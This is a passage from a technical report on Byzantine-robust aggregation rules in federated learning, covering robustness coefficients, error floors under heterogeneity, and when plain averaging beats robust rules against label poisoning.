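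In the earlier four-participant example, the benign models were (2, 1), (4, 1) and (3, 4), and the attacker moved the plain average to (100, 0) by sending (391, −6). With A = 1, the trimmed mean discards 2 and 391 for the first parameter and −6 and 4 for the second. The result is (3.5, 1), which is 1.12 from the benign mean of (3, 2). With four participants, the median gives the same result. Krum's selection is a tie between (2, 1) and (4, 1), each 1.41 from the benign mean. Replacing 391 with a million would change none of these results.

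Centered clipping is closer to the ordinary clipping discussed earlier, and the same limit of 2αC applies to the shift in one round. It also shares the weakness that C has to suit the spread of the honest updates. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) cites a proof that centered clipping is robust when up to 10% of participants are malicious and C is set correctly, but it leaves open how to adapt C automatically.

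### A common measure of robustness

*Fixing by Mixing* introduced a measure that allows comparisons between rules. Let V be the honest spread, meaning the mean squared distance of the honest vectors from their own mean. A rule is (A, κ)-robust if, for any n vectors and any choice of n − A of them as the honest ones,

(distance from the rule's output to the honest mean)² ≤ κV.

The attackers' vectors don't appear on the right-hand side of the bound, so it holds whatever they send. The plain average has no finite κ, because one attacker can move it any distance without changing V.

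The error here is the distance from the benign-only baseline. In the example, V is (2 + 2 + 4)/3, or about 2.67, and the trimmed mean's squared error is 1.25, so the ratio of squared error to V is 0.47. The coefficient κ must be at least as large as the largest ratio any set of vectors can produce.

No rule can make κ arbitrarily small for a given malicious share. The proof in *Fixing by Mixing* needs only one parameter. Suppose n − A participants send 0 and A participants send 1. If the participants at 1 are the attackers, the honest spread is zero, so the rule has to return exactly 0. But the participants at 1 may instead be honest, with the A attackers among those who sent 0. The server receives the same messages in both cases, so the rule still returns 0. The honest group now consists of n − 2A zeros and A ones, which gives

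honest mean = A/(n − A), V = A(n − 2A)/(n − A)².

The squared error is A²/(n − A)². Dividing it by V gives

κ ≥ A/(n − 2A). ∎

With n = 10 and A = 2, the second honest group has six zeros and two ones. Its mean is 0.25 and its spread is 0.1875. The squared error is 0.0625, a third of the spread, so κ ≥ 1/3.

The same example shows why n must be greater than 2A. Otherwise, the second honest group could consist entirely of ones, and the rule would have to return both 0 and 1. This condition matches Davies and Gather's limit of about one half for the breakdown point.

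### How good are the actual rules?

*Fixing by Mixing* also proves an upper bound on κ for each rule. Krum's proof is short. The update that Krum picks has a score of at most 2(n − A)V, because it has the lowest score and the average score of the honest updates is no higher than that. At least n − 2A of the n − A neighbours in this score are honest. For each honest neighbour,

(distance from Krum's pick to the honest mean)² ≤ 2(distance from the pick to the neighbour)² + 2(distance from the neighbour to the honest mean)².

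Adding this up over the honest neighbours gives at most 4(n − A)V from the first term and 2(n − A)V from the second. Dividing by n − 2A gives

κ = 6(n − A)/(n − 2A) = 6(1 + A/(n − 2A)).

For n = 10 participants, of whom A = 2 are malicious, the squared distance between Krum's output and the honest mean is at most 8 times the average squared deviation of the honest updates from that mean. Krum's output can therefore be at most √8, or about 2.8, times the typical honest deviation from the honest mean. The factor on the squared distance never falls below 6, however rare the attackers are.

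The proved coefficient is 4(1 + A/(n − 2A))² for either kind of median and 6(A/(n − 2A))(1 + A/(n − 2A)) for the trimmed mean. All of them depend only on the malicious share:

| Malicious share | Lower limit for any rule | Trimmed mean | Median | Krum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.06 | 4.1 | 6.1 |
| 10% | 0.13 | 0.84 | 5.1 | 6.8 |
| 20% | 0.33 | 2.7 | 7.1 | 8.0 |
| 40% | 2.0 | 36 | 36 | 18 |

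Only the trimmed mean's coefficient shrinks towards zero as attackers become rare. This difference comes from the rules themselves, not from weak proofs. Suppose ten honest participants split evenly between −1 and +1, and one attacker sends +1. The honest mean is 0 and the honest spread is 1, but the median and Krum both return +1, so κ is at least 1 for both. The trimmed mean discards one value from each end and returns 1/9. With one attacker, the median and Krum still return +1 for any larger honest group that splits evenly.

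Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, define a rule's robustness coefficient as the smallest κ that works. Their proof for Krum splits the distance in the inequality above more efficiently, which replaces the 6 with (√2 + 1)², or about 5.83. For n = 10 and A = 2, the upper bound falls only from 8 to 7.8. They also construct a case showing that Krum's coefficient is at least 1 for the same n and A, so it lies between 1 and 7.8.

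Their main subject is MultiKrum, which averages the m updates with the lowest scores instead of returning just one. Practitioners often prefer it to Krum, but Bareilles and colleagues found no earlier proof that it was robust. When m = n − A, they prove that its coefficient is at most

((n − A)/(n − 2A)) × (√((n − 2A)/(n − A)) + √(2A/(n − A)) + A/(n − A))²,

and at least 4A/(n − 2A) if n > 3A. This upper bound stays above 1 even when attackers are very rare, so it leaves open whether MultiKrum has the same weakness as Krum.

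A small change to the proof settles the question. The published argument limits the combined deviation of the honest updates that MultiKrum keeps as if they could all point the same way. But all honest deviations from the honest mean add up to zero, so those it keeps must exactly balance the honest ones it discards, and it discards at most A of them. With q = A/(n − A) and r = A/(n − 2A), the bound becomes

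κ ≤ (√q + √r(√2 + √q))².

| Attackers among 100 | Published lower bound | Published upper bound | Upper bound after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 1.33 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 2.62 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 1.33 | 4.43 | 2.58 |

The last column is an original calculation. It shows that MultiKrum's coefficient, like the trimmed mean's, falls roughly in proportion to the malicious share when attackers are rare.

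### Does the error grow with α or with √α?

For the best rules, κ is roughly proportional to α when α is small. Because κ is defined using the squared error, the error bound grows as √α times the typical honest deviation, √V. Quadrupling the number of attackers therefore doubles the bound. Other papers give error bounds proportional to α, which looks much better.

The difference comes from how they measure honest spread. *Fixing by Mixing* uses the mean square. Peng and colleagues instead use the largest distance, written ξ, between any honest participant's gradient and the honest mean. The example with zeros and ones shows how the two fit together. With 100 participants and A = 1, the second honest group has 98 zeros and a single one:

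| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Error of a rule that returns 0 | 0.0101 |
| Typical honest deviation (√V) | 0.1000 |
| Largest honest deviation (ξ) | 0.9899 |

The error is about √α times the typical deviation, which is also about α times the largest deviation, because the largest is ten times the typical one.

In general, the error in this example is A/(n − A), and the largest honest deviation is (n − 2A)/(n − A) or A/(n − A), whichever is greater. A rule that returns the majority's value when all honest participants agree therefore has an error of at least

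min{A/(n − 2A), 1} × ξ

in the worst case. For n = 10 and A = 2, this is ξ/3.

For a single parameter, the trimmed mean comes within a factor of three of this limit when A/(n − 2A) is at most 1. Any malicious value that remains after trimming lies between two honest values, so it is at most ξ from the honest mean. At most A malicious values remain, and trimming removes at most 2A honest ones, so the error is at most 3Aξ/(n − 2A).

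Which bound is better depends on the honest data. If all honest updates are about equally far from their mean, ξ and √V are nearly equal, and a bound proportional to α is much tighter. The √α bound allows for an honest minority, about as large as the group of attackers, whose updates are far from everyone else's. Some federated systems may well have such a minority, for example a few hospitals that treat a rare disease.

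### Rules that ignore unusual participants

Robust rules can reduce accuracy even without attackers, because they tend to discard information that only a few participants have. Karimireddy and colleagues trained digit-recognition models with 20 honest participants, using data in which some digits were much rarer than others. When every participant had a similar mixture of digits, all the rules gave about 98% accuracy. When the data were split by digit, plain averaging and centered clipping still gave 98.8%, but accuracy fell to 89.9% with Krum, 82.6% with the geometric median and 80.4% with the ordinary median. According to Karimireddy and colleagues, the models trained with these last three rules had learned only the two or three most common digits.

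The proposed remedy, bucketing, randomly divides the updates into small groups, averages each group, and applies the robust rule to the averages. Groups of two raised the geometric median's accuracy from 82.6% to 97.3% and the ordinary median's from 80.4% to 95.6%. The averages differ less than the original updates, but one attacker can corrupt a whole group, so with groups of two the share of malicious inputs can double.

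*Fixing by Mixing* proposes a deterministic method called nearest-neighbour mixing. Before applying the robust rule, the server replaces each update with the average of the n − A updates nearest to it, including itself. If the rule alone has a coefficient of κ, the combination has a coefficient of at most 8A(κ + 1)/(n − A). With 1% of participants malicious, this lowers Krum's bound from 6.1 to 0.57, but with 20% it raises the bound from 8 to 18. Mixing improves Krum's guarantee only when fewer than about 10% of participants are malicious.

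Experiments suggest that mixing is more useful than this bound implies. The researchers trained digit-recognition networks with 17 participants who held very different data. Four of the participants were malicious. Without attackers, plain averaging reached 98% accuracy. The table gives each rule's accuracy under the most damaging of five attacks.

| Rule | Alone | After mixing |
|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10% | 70% |
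| Median | 19% | 75% |
| Trimmed mean | 27% | 79% |
| Geometric median | 58% | 75% |

With these numbers of participants, mixing raises the bound on Krum's coefficient from 8.7 to 24, yet Krum's worst accuracy rose from 10% to 70%. The coefficient describes the worst possible set of vectors, so rules can rank differently by proved coefficient than by performance under known attacks. The trimmed mean has by far the best coefficient at low malicious shares, but it did worse than the geometric median when neither used mixing. Its coefficient also doesn't show how it compares with a plain average when attackers can only corrupt their data. Peng and colleagues show that the average can do better in that case.

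### The error floor in training

In training, the server applies the rule to new updates every round, so the rule's error recurs. The earlier inequality for a smooth loss guarantees that the loss falls in a round only if the true gradient's length, g, exceeds the error's length, b. With a robust rule, the true gradient is the honest participants' mean gradient, and b² is at most κV.

How V changes during training therefore matters. Many papers assume that it never exceeds some constant G². Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, point out that this fails even for least-squares regression, which fits a line to data, and use a weaker assumption:

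V ≤ G² + B²g².

G measures how much the honest participants can still disagree when their mean gradient is zero. B measures how fast that disagreement can grow as the mean gradient gets longer.

Suppose a model has one parameter, w, and there are four equally common kinds of honest participant, with gradients 1.5w + 1, 1.5w − 1, 0.5w + 1 and 0.5w − 1. The mean gradient is w. The deviations from it are 0.5w + 1, 0.5w − 1, −0.5w + 1 and −0.5w − 1, and the mean of their squares is 1 + 0.25w², so G = 1 and B = 0.5.

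Putting this assumption into the condition g² > b², the loss is certain to fall as long as g² > κ(G² + B²g²), or, if κB² < 1,

g² > κG²/(1 − κB²).

The right-hand side is the error floor. Allouah and colleagues prove that over T rounds with step size 1/L, the average of g² is at most this floor plus 2L(F₀ − F_min)/((1 − κB²)T), where F is now the honest participants' average loss. More rounds shrink only the second term. If κB² is 1 or more, the proof gives no bound.

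The next table gives the square root of the floor for ten participants, two of them attackers, with G = 1. This is the gradient length at which progress is no longer certain. In the example above, where B = 0.5, it is also the distance from the best value of w.

| Coefficient | B = 0 | B = 0.5 | B = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, the lower limit for any rule | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| 8/3, proved for the trimmed mean | 1.63 | 2.83 | No guarantee |
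| 8, proved for Krum | 2.83 | No guarantee | No guarantee |

Training may still succeed without a guarantee, since the true coefficients may be lower than the proved ones. The factor 1 − κB² also appears in the bound on training time. This factor is 1/3 for the trimmed mean with B = 0.5, so the second term takes three times as many rounds to shrink to a given size. Allouah and colleagues observed some slowing in experiments but don't know whether every robust method must slow training.

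### Why no method can avoid the floor

Karimireddy and colleagues proved that some error is unavoidable when G > 0. For any training method, they construct honest losses with B = 0 for which the squared gradient at the final model is at least of order αG², however long training runs. This happens because, as in the example with zeros and ones, the server can't distinguish an attacker's unusual update from that of an honest participant with rare data.

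Allouah and colleagues extended this limit to B > 0. They show that no method can guarantee a squared gradient below

(1/4) × AG²/(n − (2 + B²)A).

A rule with the smallest possible coefficient, κ = A/(n − 2A), would have a floor exactly four times as high. No rule is known to achieve this coefficient, but combining nearest-neighbour mixing with a rule such as the trimmed mean or Krum comes within a constant factor of it.

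The denominator reaches zero when the malicious share α equals 1/(2 + B²). Allouah and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a finite error at or above this share. Heterogeneity therefore lowers the breakdown point from one half to 1/(2 + B²), which is 44% for B = 0.5 and 33% for B = 1.

Their least-squares example illustrates where B comes from. One participant's gradient is w, while the other's is always zero because its data contain no information about that parameter. The mean gradient is w/2 and the spread is w²/4, so G = 0 and B = 1. More generally, if a fraction p of honest participants have the same information about a parameter and the rest have none, then B² = 1/p − 1. The breakdown point is p/(1 + p), the malicious share at which there are as many attackers as informed honest participants. For example, if only 10 of 100 honest participants have relevant data, ten attackers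 are enough, even though honest participants outnumber them ten to one. The server receives gradients from two groups of ten that point to different values, and zero gradients from the other 90, so it can't tell which group is honest.

Allouah and colleagues tested four rules with nearest-neighbour mixing on digit recognition, giving each of ten honest participants images of a single digit. All four failed once more than a quarter of participants were malicious, well short of one half. A breakdown point of one quarter corresponds to B² = 2. The result fits the theory but can't show that every other rule would fail at that point.

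In a least-squares test with 20 honest participants, the upper bound followed the shape of the measured error, but it exceeded the loss before training began when more than a quarter of participants were malicious. For convex losses, Allouah and colleagues show that B² can be set to 2L_max/μ − 1, where L_max is the greatest curvature of any honest participant's loss and μ is the smallest curvature of their average loss. If L_max is ten times μ, B² is 19, and even a rule with the smallest possible coefficient would have a guarantee only when fewer than 4.8% of participants are malicious. The true B may be much smaller, but a server that can't see the data would have difficulty confirming that.

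The floor disappears if G = 0, meaning that every honest participant's gradient is zero when their mean gradient is zero. Karimireddy and colleagues argue that this typically holds for models with enough parameters to fit everybody's training data. They prove that the gradient then shrinks towards zero despite the attackers, provided B² is less than 1/(60cα), where c is a constant that depends on the rule. With c = 1 and 1% of participants malicious, B² would have to be below about 1.7. Honest gradients become more alike as training progresses, which leaves attackers less room to influence the rule. However, the theorem covers only the honest participants' own losses, and a model that fits all the training data may still predict new examples poorly.

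In *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity*, Shi, Peng and colleagues (2025) separate the floor from the error that more computation can remove. For B = 0, they prove that the gradient length can't be guaranteed to fall below the order of √(ρα) × G, where ρα plays the role of κ. They also design training methods that reach the floor with fewer gradient calculations but don't lower it. For non-convex losses, these methods match the lower bound on the floor up to a constant. For strongly convex losses, a gap of √(L/μ) remains, which is a factor of ten if the greatest curvature is 100 times the smallest.

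### What momentum removes

So far, honest participants have calculated exact gradients on all their data. In practice, they usually use small random batches, which add noise. If the noise has variance σ², the honest updates differ by roughly G² + σ² even when g is zero, and attackers can exploit both parts. Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, prove that the floor on the squared gradient is then of order

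κ(G² + σ²)/(1 − κB²).

Local momentum removes the noise term. Each participant sends a running average of its gradients instead of the latest one:

new message = β × previous message + (1 − β) × latest gradient,

where β is between 0 and 1. The noise in different batches is independent, so it largely cancels over many rounds. Differences between participants' data persist from round to round and don't cancel. With suitably small steps and β close to 1, the floor is of order κG²/(1 − κB²). (One displayed formula in the paper swaps G and B, but the corollary behind it has them the right way round.) If G = 1 and σ = 3, momentum lowers the order of the squared floor by a factor of ten, from 10κ/(1 − κB²) to κ/(1 − κB²).

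Ruan and colleagues also prove lower bounds that match both floors up to constants, so nobody can improve either floor by more than a constant factor using κ, G, B and σ alone. The proof uses a rule built for the purpose, which makes as large an error as its coefficient allows, in a consistent direction, every round. A particular rule, such as the trimmed mean, might still do better than its coefficient suggests.

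Their experiments on digit recognition separate the two sources of error. With no attackers, momentum made almost no difference when participants' data differed greatly and each batch held 64 images, and the robust rules stayed behind plain averaging. When the data were similar and each batch held a single image, momentum brought the robust rules close to plain averaging. When four of 17 participants were malicious, with very different data and small batches, momentum helped under all three attacks tested, but the robust rules still did worse than an average of the honest participants alone. The same pattern appeared with a larger network trained on CIFAR-10.

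### How close can a rule get with many parameters?

The coefficient κ compares a rule's error with the honest spread. *Centroid Approximation for Byzantine-Tolerant Federated Learning* (Cambus, Melnyk and colleagues, 2025) instead compares the error with the server's uncertainty. The server can assume that at least n − A of the updates are honest, but it cannot identify them. It can calculate the average of every possible group of n − A updates and find the smallest ball that contains all these averages. If exactly A participants are malicious, one of the averages is the honest mean, or centroid, so choosing the ball's centre would keep the server's error no greater than the ball's radius, R.

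But attackers can make R as large as they like by sending extreme updates, which drags the centre far from every honest update. Cambus and colleagues report that, for this reason, closeness to the centroid by this measure didn't give good results in experiments. They therefore also consider box validity, which requires each entry of the output to lie within the range of the honest participants' values for that entry. The trimmed mean and the median both satisfy it.

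This condition has a price in models with many parameters. For d parameters and fewer than a third of participants malicious, no rule that satisfies it can guarantee an error below

min{√((n − A)/A), √d} × R.

An existing rule guarantees an error of at most 2√min{n, d} × R. These formulas come from the paper's introduction. The abstract gives the lower bound with (n − A)/A but omits the square root. A direct calculation rules out that larger bound, because the trimmed mean's error is of order √n × R when there are one attacker and many parameters.

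Suppose 100 participants, one of whom may be malicious, train a model with 100 parameters. Each participant's update has a 1 in a different entry and zeros everywhere else. For each entry, the only participant who sent a 1 might be the attacker, in which case every honest value is 0. Box validity therefore forces the rule to return 0 for every entry, which discards everything the participants learned. The honest mean has 1/99 in each of 99 entries, so its length, and therefore the rule's error, is about 0.1. This is about ten times the radius R, which is only about 0.01.

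The same result is as good as possible by the other measure. The squared error is 1/99 and the honest spread is 98/99, so their ratio is 1/98, which equals the lower limit A/(n − 2A). A rule can therefore have a coefficient close to that limit and still discard all the participants' specialised knowledge.

For large models, d is usually much greater than n, so the number of participants sets the limit. With 100 participants and ten attackers, the lower bound is 3R and the upper bound is 20R, and better rules or stronger proofs could narrow that gap. A stricter condition would require the output to be a weighted average of honest updates, with no negative weights. Cambus and colleagues give a rule that meets this condition, but it needs more than (d + 1)A participants. For the digit-recognition network with 199,210 parameters mentioned earlier, the rule would need at least 199,212 participants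 to protect against a single attacker.

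## When does plain averaging have the smaller bound?

A robust rule's error bound depends on how much honest participants differ, even if the attack is weak. Plain averaging's bound depends on how far the attackers' messages are from honest ones. Plain averaging can therefore have the smaller bound when the attack is weak and honest data vary widely. Peng and colleagues prove this for malicious participants who mislabel their data but otherwise follow the protocol.

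As before, ξ is the largest distance between any honest participant's gradient and the honest mean. In this section, Δ is the largest distance between a poisoned gradient and that same mean, so the baseline is the benign-only one. The plain average differs from the honest mean by α times the attackers' average deviation, so its error in one round is at most αΔ. A robust rule's error is at most ρξ, where the coefficient ρ depends on the rule and can't be below α/(1 − 2α) when α is at most a third. Plain averaging therefore has a smaller bound than any robust rule can have if

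Δ < ξ/(1 − 2α).

The right-hand side is 1.25ξ when 10% of participants are malicious and 2.5ξ when 30% are.

### Why wrong labels keep Δ finite

As explained earlier, each class's part of the gradient in softmax regression averages the participant's feature vectors, each times a multiplier between −1 and 1. If features are never negative, the K parts together are therefore at most √K times as long as the average feature vector. The honest mean gradient has the same kind of limit, and adding the two gives the earlier bound,

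Δ ≤ 2√K × length of the longest average feature vector held by any participant.

A slightly different calculation, original to this report, removes the dependence on K. If the model gives an example's labelled class probability p, the multiplier for that class is p − 1 and the others add up to 1 − p. The squares of all the multipliers therefore add up to at most 2, so one example's gradient is at most √2 times as long as its feature vector. This gives Δ ≤ 2√2 × the largest average length of any participant's feature vectors, even if some features are negative. With ten classes the factor falls from 6.3 to 2.8, but this bound uses the average length of the vectors, which can exceed the length of their average.

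Plain averaging has the smaller bound only if Δ isn't much larger than ξ, so a finite Δ isn't enough, and Peng and colleagues also bound ξ from below. If each honest participant holds a single class that no other honest participant has, ξ is at least (1 − 1/N)(1 − 1/K) times the length of the longest average feature vector among them. With nine honest participants and ten classes, that factor is 0.8. If the attacker's feature vectors are no longer than the honest ones, Δ is then at most 6.3/0.8, or about 7.9, times ξ. This shows that Δ and ξ are of the same order, but not that Δ is below 1.25ξ. In the measurements described earlier, though, Δ and ξ were close when each participant held one class.

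### Three bounds on the error floor

Over many rounds, these errors lead to floors on the average squared length of the honest participants' mean gradient. Peng and colleagues prove three results:

- With plain averaging, the floor is at most of order α²Δ².
- With a robust rule, it is at most of order ρ²ξ².
- No method can guarantee a floor below the order of α² × min(Δ², ξ²).

The first result holds for any malicious share below 100%, the second only below one half. Both cover training with momentum on random examples.

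The proof of the third result resembles the earlier one with zeros and ones. One of ten participants has data with an unusual label, and the server can't determine whether that participant or one of the other nine is malicious. It therefore produces the same model in both situations. The honest participants' mean gradient at that model differs between the two situations by αc, where c is a distance chosen in the proof. By the triangle inequality, at least one of the two mean gradients has length αc/2 or more. With α = 0.1 and c = 1, no method can guarantee a gradient shorter than 0.05.

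The unusual participant is malicious in one situation and honest in the other, so its deviation must stay within both limits, and c can be no larger than the smaller of Δ and ξ. The argument applies to any method whose output doesn't depend on which participants are honest, so it doesn't apply to a server that knows whom to trust.

If Δ is no larger than ξ, the lower bound is of order α²Δ², which matches the upper bound for plain averaging. If Δ is a few times ξ, the two bounds still differ only by a constant factor. So plain averaging is order-optimal in these cases, as no other method can improve on it by more than a constant factor. That factor can be large, because the proved upper bound is 15α²Δ² and the lower bound is α² min(Δ², ξ²)/8, which differ by a factor of 120 even when Δ = ξ. For exact gradients, the inequality for smooth losses used earlier gives an upper bound of α²Δ², which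 reduces the gap to a factor of eight.

When honest participants have nearly identical data, a robust rule has the smaller bound. ξ and the robust rule's floor are then both close to zero, while the bound for plain averaging stays at α²Δ².

### Comparing particular rules

Peng and colleagues compare plain averaging with the trimmed mean, centered clipping and FABA, which repeatedly discards the message farthest from the average of the remaining messages until it has discarded as many as there are attackers. In their table of error orders, they assume that Δ is of the same order as ξ. The last two columns give the value of each expression at ξ = 1.

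| Rule | Order of the squared gradient error | α = 0.1 | α = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | α²ξ²/(1 − 2α)² | 0.016 | 0.56 |
| Centered clipping | αξ² | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| FABA | α²ξ²/(1 − 3α)² | 0.020 | 9.0 |
| Plain average | α²ξ² | 0.010 | 0.09 |
| Lower bound for any method | α²ξ² | 0.010 | 0.09 |

These values are orders rather than predicted errors, because each expression leaves out a constant and the constants differ between rules. At α = 0.3, the proved values of ρ² are 7.2 for centered clipping (24α) and 5.1 for the trimmed mean with a single parameter (9α²/(1 − 2α)²), even though centered clipping appears to do better when the constants are left out.

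The trimmed mean's entry also leaves out a factor that is not constant. For a model with d parameters, the proved coefficient is

ρ = (3α/(1 − 2α)) × min{√d, √N}.

In a large model, the bound on the squared error is therefore N times as high as for a single parameter. This factor reflects more than a weakness of the proof. In the earlier example where 100 participants each learn about a different parameter, the trimmed mean's error is about 0.1 and the largest honest deviation is about 1, so the trimmed mean's coefficient is at least 0.1. That is ten times the lower bound for α = 0.01. So in large models the trimmed mean doesn't match the lower bound, even when attackers are rare.

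Both upper bounds have the same constant, 15, so comparing αΔ with ρξ also shows which proved floor is lower. The next table gives the largest Δ for which plain averaging has the smaller bound, assuming ten participants and a model with many parameters. The values are this report's own calculations from the proved coefficients.

| Compared with | One attacker | Three attackers |
|---|---|---|
| The lowest ρ any rule could have | 1.25ξ | 2.5ξ |
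| FABA | 2.9ξ | 20ξ |
| Trimmed mean | 11ξ | 20ξ |
| Centered clipping | 15ξ | 8.9ξ |

In softmax regression with one class per participant and one attacker, Δ is at most 7.9ξ, so plain averaging has a smaller proved bound than the trimmed mean or centered clipping. This limit on Δ is too loose to settle the comparison with FABA, but a Δ close to ξ, as in the measurements, would settle it.

### What happened in the experiments

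Peng and colleagues trained models with ten participants, one of which mislabelled its data. They used softmax regression and a small neural network to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST, and a convolutional network to classify CIFAR-10 photographs. The participants' data were identically distributed, mildly different, or split so that each participant held one class. The attacker either used a fixed pattern of wrong labels or adapted the labels to the current model. The comparison included LFighter, a defence against mislabelling that groups similar gradients and discards the smaller, denser group.

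In softmax regression with identically distributed data, every method came close to the accuracy reached without an attack, but plain averaging was visibly the worst. When the data differed mildly between participants, FABA and LFighter did best. When each participant had data from only one class, every method lost accuracy, and plain averaging did best. Plain averaging also did best with both neural networks in that setting, while the trimmed mean failed.

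Part of the loss in the one-class setting was unavoidable. The attacker held all the examples of one class, so no correctly labelled examples of that class remained. Even if the server had excluded the attacker completely, the model would have been trained on only nine of the ten classes.

An appendix repeats the neural-network experiments with two and three malicious participants out of ten. All methods became less accurate as the share of malicious participants rose, but plain averaging still generally did better than the robust rules when each participant held data from one class.

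Another appendix varies both the mix of data and the share of the attacker's labels that are wrong. A parameter β controls how evenly each digit is spread among participants, with smaller values giving a more uneven split. These are some of the accuracies for the small network on MNIST, in per cent:

| β | Attacker's labels | Plain average | Centered clipping | FABA | LFighter | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
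| 5 | All wrong | 94.2 | 93.8 | 94.2 | 94.4 | 93.7 |
| 0.1 | All wrong | 83.3 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 94.5 | 80.5 |
| 0.03 | All wrong | 83.1 | 81.5 | 74.4 | 94.0 | 75.1 |
| 0.01 | All correct | 94.6 | 91.6 | 86.8 | 86.8 | 80.1 |
| 0.01 | All wrong | 85.1 | 82.8 | 77.3 | 81.6 | 72.6 |

Peng and colleagues recommend plain averaging when data are sufficiently heterogeneous, but the table shows that even quite uneven data may not be enough. At β = 0.1, where the data were already that uneven, plain averaging was 11 percentage points behind LFighter.

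The last two rows suggest that plain averaging wins at β = 0.01 because it was already 3 to 14 points more accurate than the robust rules when the labels were correct. Mislabelling lowered its accuracy by 9.5 points, as much as it lowered FABA's and more than it lowered that of the other three rules. *On the Tension between Byzantine Robustness and No-Attack Accuracy in Distributed Learning* (Yang, Shi and Li, 2025) notes that almost no earlier theoretical work examined what robust rules do when nobody attacks.

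Applying nearest-neighbour mixing before a robust rule can reduce this drawback. *ByzFL* (2025), a software framework for testing robust federated learning, supports this step. Peng and colleagues tested their robust rules without it, so their results don't show that plain averaging would beat the best available combination of mixing and a robust rule.

### When attackers can invent their data

The case for robust rules is stronger when attackers can change more than labels. In *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024) ask whether protection against Byzantine participants is excessive if real attackers can only corrupt their data. The attackers they consider follow the protocol but may train on any data.

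They consider smooth losses whose squared gradient is at least 2μ times the distance of the loss from its minimum. Strongly convex losses satisfy this condition, as do some non-convex ones. If the mean squared spread of honest gradients is at most G², no method can guarantee a final loss closer to its minimum than the order of

αG²/μ.

The trimmed mean with momentum reaches this order even against Byzantine participants, as long as the malicious share stays below one half by a fixed margin. Protecting against the stronger attacker therefore doesn't raise the order of the error floor. It also slows training by at most a constant factor when the greatest curvature is not much larger than μ.

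This floor is proportional to α and the one from Peng and colleagues to α² only because the two papers measure honest spread differently, as in the earlier comparison of typical and largest deviations. When attackers are rare, plain averaging would be order-optimal in the example Farhadkhani and colleagues use for their proof, because its attackers deviate about as much as an unusual honest participant.

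The two sides disagree about what else an attacker's data can do. Suppose ten participants estimate a single number by minimising squared error. Nine honest participants hold the value 0 and the attacker holds one million. Plain averaging gives 100,000, while the trimmed mean gives 0. The attacker has followed the protocol, but the gradient of the squared error grows with the distance between the model and the data, so there is no finite Δ.

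Peng and colleagues therefore differ from Farhadkhani and colleagues in needing to assume that poisoned gradients stay within a finite distance of the honest mean. Plain averaging is order-optimal only if that distance is also comparable to ξ. In softmax regression, wrong labels keep the distance finite, but false features may not. An attacker who multiplies every pixel value by 1,000 also multiplies its contribution to the limit on Δ by 1,000.

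If the server clips every message to norm at most C, each message stays within 2C of the mean of the clipped honest messages. But if C is much larger than the differences between honest updates, a robust rule can have a smaller bound than plain averaging.

Farhadkhani and colleagues also consider wrong examples scattered among otherwise honest participants. If a fraction φ of every participant's examples is corrupt, the floor rises by an amount of order φσ²/μ, where σ² limits how much the gradients of one participant's good examples vary. Suppose 10% of all examples are corrupt. Concentrating them in 10% of the participants gives a floor of order 0.1G²/μ, while spreading them evenly gives one of order 0.1σ²/μ. Concentration is therefore worse when the data varies more between participants than within each participant's examples. When both kinds of corruption occur, participants must also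 apply a robust rule to their own examples to reach the optimal order.

### Errors on new data

These lower bounds apply to the loss on the honest participants' training data or on their data sources, depending on the theorem. Boudou and colleagues instead study the generalisation error, the gap between performance on training data and on fresh examples. They bound it by measuring how much the final model can change when one honest training example changes.

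Their main results use SMEA, a robust rule that averages the n − A gradients that vary least in their most variable direction. For convex losses, data poisoning adds a term of order A/(n − A) to the model's sensitivity. Byzantine participants can add a term of at least order √(A/(n − 2A)) when they make up a third or more of the group. With seven attackers among 15 participants, these expressions are 0.88 and 2.65. In simulations with 15 participants, a Byzantine attack caused a larger generalisation error than the worst data poisoning for every number of attackers from one to seven. Below one third, the theory doesn't establish whether the gap exceeds a constant factor.

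This supports treating data poisoning as a weaker threat, but robust rules also have a drawback that the error floors don't capture. Suppose three participants have gradients of 0, −1 and 0.99, and one of them may be malicious. SMEA averages the closest pair, 0 and 0.99, to get about 0.5. If one of the first participant's ten examples is changed so that the participant's gradient becomes −0.1, the closest pair is −0.1 and −1. The result is then −0.55, so changing a single example reverses the direction of training. The plain average moves only from about −0.003 to −0.037.

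Boudou and colleagues prove that SMEA can't avoid this kind of extra instability. Under plain averaging, Hardt and colleagues' argument still applies to poisoned data, because the poisoned gradients come from the same convex loss in both runs. The sensitivity is then proportional to 1/(nm), where m is the number of examples per participant. With ten participants, one attacker and 100 examples each, 1/(nm) is 0.001, while the corresponding expression in the bound for SMEA is 0.112. Lower sensitivity doesn't guarantee a better model, since attackers may still pull the average further from the honest optimum.

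Plain averaging has no optimisation guarantees against Byzantine participants, but it does have one against data poisoning if no example's gradient is longer than some constant C, as Boudou and colleagues assume. Δ is then at most 2C, so plain averaging has a finite floor of order α²C². Their statement that it has no optimisation guarantees when participants misbehave is therefore too broad for the data poisoning they study. They suggest using zero-knowledge proofs to check that participants' data lie in an allowed range and that their updates follow from data they committed to in advance. Such checks could enforce the limit on gradient length, though they can't detect false labels.

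### Learning without a server

In decentralised learning, participants exchange models with their neighbours in a network instead of sending them to a server. A robust rule must therefore tolerate the malicious share in each neighbourhood, which can be much higher than the overall share.

Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks*, prove that a suitably weighted average has a floor of order α²Δ², where α is the malicious share of the whole network. When Δ is comparable to ξ, the best robust rules of the kind they study have a floor of order α_max²ξ², where α_max is the largest malicious share that any honest participant has among itself and its neighbours. In one of their test networks, one participant in ten is malicious, but some honest participants have only two neighbours, the attacker and one honest participant.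 α_max is then 1/3, so the order of the robust rules' floor is about 11 times that of the weighted average's. If removing the attacker would split the honest participants into separate groups, the theorem for robust rules gives no guarantee.

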